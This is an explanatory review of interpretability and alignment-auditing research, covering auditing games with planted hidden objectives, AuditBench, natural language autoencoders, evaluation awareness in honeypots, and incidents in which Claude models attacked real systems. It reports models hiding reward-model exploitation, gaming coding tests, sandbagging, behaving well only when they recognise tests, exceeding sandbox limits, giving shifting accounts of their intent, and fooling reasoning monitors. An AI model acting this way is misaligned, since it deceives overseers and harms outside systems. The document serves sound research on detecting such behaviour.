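The maze network saw the whole maze and had a single task. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried similar methods on a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step the model received a list of available actions. Of the 2,071 actions they collected, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. Many of the invented actions involved searching or exploring, so they fitted a strategy that would have made sense on a different website.

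A linear probe could often predict these errors before the model had written anything. It rated an invented action higher than a valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

This intervention was successful by the usual standards, but it didn't explain the errors. Steering along the same direction lost much of its effect after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed most involved corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. Ready-made sparse autoencoders produced no features that explained the errors.

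Patching also works less well for agents because it needs two runs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by taking the action the model had chosen off its list of valid actions. The model invented an action in only 38% of these cases, and after one different step the two runs were on different pages with different histories. When the agent did choose a valid action, the source of its choice varied. In half of these steps, it had used the same value before and could recover it from its record of earlier actions when the researchers corrupted the list.

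An analyst looking for a goal in this agent would face the same problems. A state that seems to mean "find the search box" might be a temporary step toward the car, and might not determine what the agent does on the next page.

### Beliefs, desires and behavior

Suppose researchers do find a state that reliably steers an agent. Philosophers disagree about what more they would need before calling it a belief, a desire or an intention. Many look for internal states that play the role these attitudes play in people. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe several such proposals before criticizing the approach:

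- For Herrmann and Levinstein, a belief has to be generally accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across many subjects and guide what the system does.
- Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require a desire to make the system tend to act in ways that would bring about the desired outcome if its beliefs were true. This is close to the definition of a represented goal.
- Williams requires an intention to involve commitment, so that it fits with other intentions and resists reconsideration. He finds that some states in language models meet several of his conditions but not clearly this one.

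Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A climber may think a rope is probably fine but accept that it is damaged and refuse to use it. If she were only using the rope to tie up a parcel, she would stop treating it as damaged. Her belief about the rope would stay the same unless she got new evidence. To tell belief from acceptance, an observer has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what she does.

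When a probe is trained on sentences labeled "true" or "false", the direction it finds might correspond to what the model believes, what it accepts for the current task, or what experts widely believe. The training doesn't distinguish between these because they mostly coincide in the examples. Some early probes for truth failed when researchers tested them on sentences containing "not". Later work found directions that carry over better to new subjects, but Friedman and Duede see no consensus that language models have beliefs.

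Friedman and Duede also argue that evidence from a single task can mislead. Claude can choose the word that will end a line of rhyming verse before writing the words before it. In one case it had settled on "hat", but "cat" also influenced the line. Williams takes this as a sign that the model wasn't fully committed to "hat". They reply that people often carry out a plan while keeping a second option open, so the same evidence could indicate a more sophisticated planner. Observing the model in other situations might show which reading is better.

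The same objection applies to goals. Two robots may each encode the charger's position in their networks and steer toward it, one because someone told it to go there and the other because training made it seek chargers regardless of its instructions. A probe could find the same state in both. The simplest way to tell them apart is to give each robot a different instruction and see whether it still goes to the charger.

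Researchers who look inside models can fairly reply that behavior is ambiguous too. Reversing both an agent's goal and its way of planning can leave every action unchanged, so no amount of varied behavior can identify the goal without further assumptions. Goldstein and Levinstein add that behavioral evidence is more limited for language models than for people, while researchers have complete access to the models' internals. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer, and that behavioral studies have to allow for this.

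An analyst can also vary the stakes and record activations at the same time. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for such a study would be a research project of its own, but they don't call it impossible. They accept that studies of internals can produce important results, and mainly want behavior to supply the hypotheses. In their example from neuroscience, researchers first studied how electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers learned that prey produce much narrower signals only when they watched the fish hunt. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

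The objection is strongest against a probe tested on one kind of input. It is weaker against an intervention that redirects an agent in many different situations, because that experiment already includes the varied behavior that Friedman and Duede ask for. Aghzal and colleagues' results support the need for this variety, since a direction that seemed to cause an error under one prompt format mattered much less under another.

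### Why two laboratories changed direction

The most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability was to eventually understand a model's whole computation, including any goals in it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it had moved away from this aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them, in their own work and in other people's. Existing methods struggled with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of thought. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers alter one part, which makes interventions harder to interpret.

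Sparse autoencoders were part of the disappointment. Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. They had also expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to work better in new conditions, but the probes mostly did not. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team found it better to collect suitable examples and use a simpler method.

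One of Anthropic's experiments helped persuade the DeepMind team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case.

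The experiment showed that the model's good test results had depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested. It didn't identify the goal behind the misaligned behavior. Nanda and colleagues also warn that it is hard to verify that such an edit removes only the awareness of being tested, since the edit itself could cause bad behavior.

Nanda and colleagues now choose practical problems on which they can measure success, such as finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it makes it much easier to tell what is happening in a model. It cites progress in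 finding circuits (the connected parts of a network that carry out a task) that are simpler but still closely match the network's behavior. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the search for full understanding will succeed with more time, but they consider it one of several approaches worth trying.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favors work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its text may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved outside tests, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens,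 investigators want to know what the model was "thinking".

Anthropic has tried to make activations easier to read by translating them into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns activations into a description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone:

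activations h → description in words → rebuilt activations ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their main examples with other methods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as an advance on sparse autoencoders, whose output is still too complex to understand without further interpretation.

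But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could help the second copy rebuild the activations and still contain a false statement about what they mean. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now watches its deployed models with monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defense. If such a tool described the agent on the grid as "trying to reach B", an analyst would still have to edit the activations and see whether the agent went somewhere else.

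## Which kind of evidence finds hidden behavior in controlled tests?

Researchers rarely know what goal a model has, so they can't easily check whether a method has found it. An *auditing game* avoids this problem. One group trains a model to have a certain behavior or objective and to hide it. A second group then investigates the model without knowing what was hidden. Because the first group knows what it trained into the model, it can judge which methods reveal it.

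### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective they planted concerned *reward models*, which predict how highly people would rate a response. Developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model. The reward model's scores can be wrong, so a language model may learn to give responses that score well but people don't want.

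Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, report that its training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second, the model was trained to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

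They held back the other five to test whether the model had learned a general objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, did the same when they built a public version from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Their model also exploited the held-back biases, which it had only read about. This suggests it had learned to please reward models in general, not just a list of separate habits.

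Four teams of researchers investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

The winning teams had training data as well as white-box access, so their success doesn't show that white-box access made the difference. Anthropic says interpretability tools helped in its earlier experiments with this model because they let auditors trace its odd behavior back to the data that caused it.

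In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it settled on one idea too early. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high for other models. Interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data by meaning were both key to finding the objective.

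These two kinds of tool may have served much the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way to search those documents.

Black-box methods had some success against the original model. When Marks and colleagues had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. The same method almost never worked on the public version after its makers had trained it to resist questioning. They then examined its internals and found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited biases as different as adding needless decimals and recommending movies. But they already knew the objective, and they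 didn't run an auditing game to test whether an auditor would notice the feature. One might well have passed over it, because in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A game with one model can show little more than that a method works on that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, also based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviors among them. These behaviors include flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

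The researchers taught each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from demonstrations, which were 3,000 conversations showing the behavior mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to the behavior, with one of two methods. The weaker method trained models only on good, unrevealing answers, while the stronger one also penalized revealing answers. This produced four models for each behavior, or 56 in total.

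The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target, or 896 times for each tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
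| None | The agent writes messages and instructions to the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target continues an answer whose opening words are already there | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without a helper | The agent writes the prompts itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
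| Earlier test conversations | The agent reads summaries of tests that another auditing program ran | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | An added vector is meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a helper model writes many different prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results.

However, their advantage came mainly from models that had learned the behavior from documents. On those models, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker training against admissions and 82.6% after the stronger training. When these models continue raw text, they may write similar documents, which can describe the behavior. The gains were much smaller on models that had learned from demonstrations, and largely disappeared after the stronger training.

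Results for white-box tools also depended on the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five such tools, including sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed around 34%. After the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

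The best tool can vary with the behavior. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigating agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no white-box tool helped. With a helper and user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users from Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

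Another model expresses skepticism about AI regulation when someone brings up a specific law. Using chat alone, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs on one version. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behavior in 8 runs, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools with helpers did better, with 15 successes each.

### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

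Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool on its own by checking whether its output contained useful information about a hidden behavior. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent win. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and found three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use a tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the opening words of an answer, they often picked words the target would probably have used anyway. The helper model closes this part of the gap by trying many prompts that the agent doesn't have to come up with.

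Other tools distracted the agent. Targets steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time following these false leads. Agents that read summaries of earlier tests questioned the target only about a third as often as agents that could only chat.

Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. In the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code. It made a similar mistake with plain text when summaries of one model's conversations directly described the model's growing enthusiasm, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

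A low success rate can therefore be due to a weak tool, a weak auditor or both. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable. Because their auditing agent ran on a small model, AuditBench doesn't show how much a stronger auditor could learn from the same white-box evidence.

### Turning activations into sentences

Auditors might make better use of internal evidence if they could read it. This is the purpose of the *natural language autoencoders* that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from two copies of a model. Each round of training has five steps:

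1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations h at one layer and one token.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activations.
4. The researchers calculate the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

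They measure success against a simple baseline that always guesses the average activations:

score = 1 − (average rebuilding error / average error of the baseline)

If the baseline's error is 1 and the autoencoder's is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers first train both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text up to each token. Without this training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations as input. The training brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 and gives the verbalizer a readable style.

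The later training could turn the descriptions into a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To check, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

The researchers can also edit a description to test whether it captures something that affects behavior. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that the description captured how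 the model represented the reward. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Descriptions also contain false statements. In one case the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such errors are usually related to the text's subject, and broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recur at neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

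An auditor can catch a verbalizer's false statements about the text by reading the text, but she can't check its statements about the model's plans that way. Because the verbalizer is itself a language model, it might also produce claims that go beyond what the activations contain. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are much simpler and have less capacity to do this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model from the 2025 game. They trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents, but both of its copies started from the target model and so inherited what it had learned. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if its report established that the model had learned that its odd behaviors exploited documented biases in reward models.

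With the new tool, the agent could win without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical successful run, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found the behavior labeled as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in only 12% to 15% of runs with the new tool, and in under 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools.

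The autoencoder didn't help the agent find many more of the odd behaviors, but it did help connect them to a single cause. This is valuable when looking for a goal, because an auditor could find dozens of odd habits through chat without seeing what they have in common. The result depended on the layer, though, since autoencoders trained on a later one yielded references to individual biases but not to reward models.

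Access to the right training data was a strong alternative to the autoencoder. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they tended to look for the cause in the later stages.

This result also depends on how the researchers planted the objective. The model had read documents that stated its objective, and some descriptions of its activations named the Oxford study. A model that developed a goal through trial and error might have no such wording for a verbalizer to repeat.

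### How far planted behaviors resemble real ones

Many of the behaviors in AuditBench appear in ordinary conversation. A few messages are enough to reveal that a model always flatters its users, even if the model never admits it. The agent found one such behavior, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs by chatting alone. Tests of this kind favor black-box tools, which would have much less evidence to use if a model misbehaved only in rare circumstances.

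The way researchers plant behaviors can also favor white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of its activations. A goal that developed gradually during long training might be more spread out and harder to find. The comparison could therefore be unfair in either direction. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of AuditBench model is most like a model with a real hidden goal.

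Most of these behaviors are also habits, which need not serve any goal. The agent wins by describing what the model does, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and doesn't have to find a represented goal behind it. The 2025 game comes closer to a test for goals because a single objective explained many behaviors, including some that the researchers hadn't trained. But the researchers chose that objective and wrote it down for the model. Success shows that auditors can recover a planted goal, but a goal that nobody chose might look quite different.

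AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behavior and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses. An auditor of a real model has to be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors couldn't reliably distinguish harmless models from models that hid their abilities. Probes did better than black-box methods but also raised false alarms.

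Auditors do better when a model isn't trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing process on five models. Three sabotaged the company's work but hadn't been trained to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and accused neither of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the process would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging Anthropic, which is a much easier case than a model that hides its aims.

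### Better behavioral tests, or more layers?

Some researchers think that evaluators haven't yet made full use of behavior. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that most evaluations record whether an agent succeeded and ignore how. In one of their examples, two agents fix a bug in a program. One repairs the fault, while the other writes in the answers that the tests expect. Both pass, so the score M can't distinguish their policies, although they differ in a property φ that matters:

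M(π_A) = M(π_B), but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

A behavioral test adds a measurement B, based on the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ does. Here the evaluator could examine the changes each agent made to the code. In other cases she might change the environment. For example, to find out whether a shopping agent follows its user's preferences or just picks highly rated products, she could change the ratings and see whether its choices change with them.

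This would be a good way to catch the cheating programmer in AuditBench, which the agent missed despite having relevant features from a sparse autoencoder. Like any inference from behavior, it works only if the evaluator can create a situation where the two policies act differently. Cherep and colleagues mainly criticize scores that record only outcomes. They see interpretability as complementary and, like Friedman and Duede, think that behavior can help researchers decide what to look for inside a model.

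People usually argue for examining a model's internals because a deceptive model could fake its outputs but would have more trouble faking its internal computation. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he used to accept this argument and see interpretability as a path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks people who make the argument judge black-box methods strictly but assume that interpretability has no equally serious problems. Current tools describe activations with some error, and networks represent many concepts in overlapping ways, so someone who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

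Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect either approach to reach that standard for systems far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough, though he is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He also thinks evaluators could do much more with black-box methods, for instance by questioning many copies of a model separately and comparing their answers, or editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it isn't in a test.

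He still recommends investing in interpretability, as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". A second layer helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If two methods each miss 20% of deceptive models and their failures are independent, only 4% of those models get past both. If both methods miss the same models, 20% still get through.

AuditBench gives some evidence that different tools help find different hidden behaviors. Agents that read summaries of earlier tests did worse overall than agents that only chatted, but they were much better at noticing when a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs against 17). On the hardest models, though, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against admitting their behavior, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

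## How does confusing the three mislead oversight?

In an auditing game, the researchers who planted a behavior can confirm whether the auditors found it. Nobody can do this for a model in ordinary use, so an overseer who draws the wrong conclusion may not find out until the model does something unexpected. In the cases below, overseers often had good evidence but used it to answer a question that needed a different kind of evidence.

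### Reading good conduct in a test as a good goal

Developers often test a model with a *honeypot*, a simulated situation in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Good behavior in a honeypot does not prove that the model has good goals, because the model may have recognized the test and behaved well for that reason. Recognizing a test is called *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model mentions it.

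In 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model, couldn't rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes one set of 100 honeypots in which the model never misbehaved, but mentioned more than 80% of the time that the situation might be a test.

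Suppose the model had a 5% chance of misbehaving whenever it took a situation to be real. The chance of seeing no misbehavior would be only 0.6% if it took all 100 honeypots to be real, but 36% if it took just 20 of them to be real. The perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence of good behavior if the model took most of the honeypots to be tests.

Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal representations related to tests, in the experiment that later helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to change direction. The effect depended on the test:

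| Test | How often the model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Most of the vectors that the researchers tried on the honeypots produced misaligned actions at rates of 1% to 5%, or not at all. Ten random vectors of comparable size produced none, so the misbehavior wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots with no intervention. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of the newer model's good conduct.

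The result also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was hiding a bad goal, because recognizing a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions of their activations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test.

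By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. In a separate sample of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

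These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, if one description in a thousand were wrong, independently of the others, those errors would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it, apparently because the random tokens seldom came from the short passage where the model stated it.

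Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure moved in the right direction when they made tests more or less obvious. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across 11 sets of tests, measured awareness was the same or lower in the more realistic versions, although several differences were within the margin of error. The measure is useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating what a model believes in any one of them.

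Two studies presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 trained models to behave differently in tests, so the researchers knew what to look for. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams taught coding models to use type hints (labels that specify what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests, so a monitor searching it for such mentions would have found nothing. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more often.

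Probes trained on material unrelated to coding could still tell the two settings apart. Given one random passage from a test and one from simulated real use, the probes rated the test passage higher 81% of the time for the first model and 71% for the second, where guessing would give 50%.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* distinguishes recognizing a test from choosing to act on it. Strengthening a representation of the situation made a specially trained model behave more as it did in tests, but the model did not mention tests correspondingly more often. The study also tried four of Anthropic's steering strategies on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only one worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. Another strategy could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm either way. This makes the Sonnet 4.5 result harder to interpret, although Anthropic thought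 its own vectors were unlikely to affect harmfulness directly.

To infer how a model will behave in real use, evaluators need records of real use and tests that the model doesn't recognize. White-box measurements can help them identify which tests are realistic enough. Anthropic, for example, declined to publish full results from three test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognized them so often, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic reports that the later Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has only modestly affected its behavior.

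### Reading a plausible explanation as the cause

Controlled studies give limited support for the idea that people are better at spotting bad advice when it comes with an explanation.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the advice came with a heat map of the chest X-ray. The study also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

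The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, so an attentive reader could have used them to catch the bias. The failure was in how people used the explanations. Even if a developer proves that an explanation is faithful, the person who reads it may still miss the model's bias.

Simple models have this problem too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Seeing how a small model worked helped people predict its output, but people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

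*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with language models. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, since both gave them something to check.

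Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to verify. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when checking the advice took much less effort than solving the maze. A highlighted route makes advice about a difficult maze easy to check, because a person can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall.

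AI monitors can make the same mistake as people. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on records of the security incidents described below. The monitors caught most of the incidents but would have missed the worst one. In that case, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

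In each case, the overseer needed evidence that didn't come from the explanation. A hospital can compare a model's advice with confirmed diagnoses, and a developer can change the supposed cause of an output and see whether the output changes. A second monitor could examine an agent's actions without reading its reasoning. It would miss warnings that appear only in the reasoning, but the agent's account of the situation couldn't mislead it.

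### Reading a model's account, or an internal signal, as intent

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In their written reasoning, the models regularly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic said they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise.

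Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after a longer investigation. It wrote that it should have avoided making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then, the investigators had compared the model's reasoning with several other kinds of evidence.

They first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system by showing separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so during its task.

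The investigators then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed what it had seen. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish.

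These reruns test what the model would do under different conditions, which its written reasoning cannot establish. Strong hints changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. After a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly for the simple reason that it had already started.

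The model gave inconsistent answers when asked directly. It acknowledged possible harm in response to 13% of ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of questions presented as private notes that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

The activations suggested that the model may have had doubts it didn't express. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where its reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions contained signs that the situation was real. A second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty when the model described a simulation than in comparable text (11.6% of tokens against 8.2%).

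Anthropic doesn't claim that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real and lied, though someone could easily conclude that from this. It calls the evidence from activations weak and inconclusive on its own. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were of the model "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may only summarize the text. The evidence would be stronger if amplifying the internal signal for "real" made the model stop.

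Models can give different reasons for similar actions. Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but in its reasoning it correctly identified the company as real and assumed it was a permitted target. When investigators reran the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which supported its written reasoning.

In the other incident, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. When the investigators reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of concern for others. When asked whether it would continue if it were certain a target was real, the model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack a real target. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after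 arguing that the targets were simulated. Relying on either a single run or the model's stated intentions would have given too favorable a picture of it.

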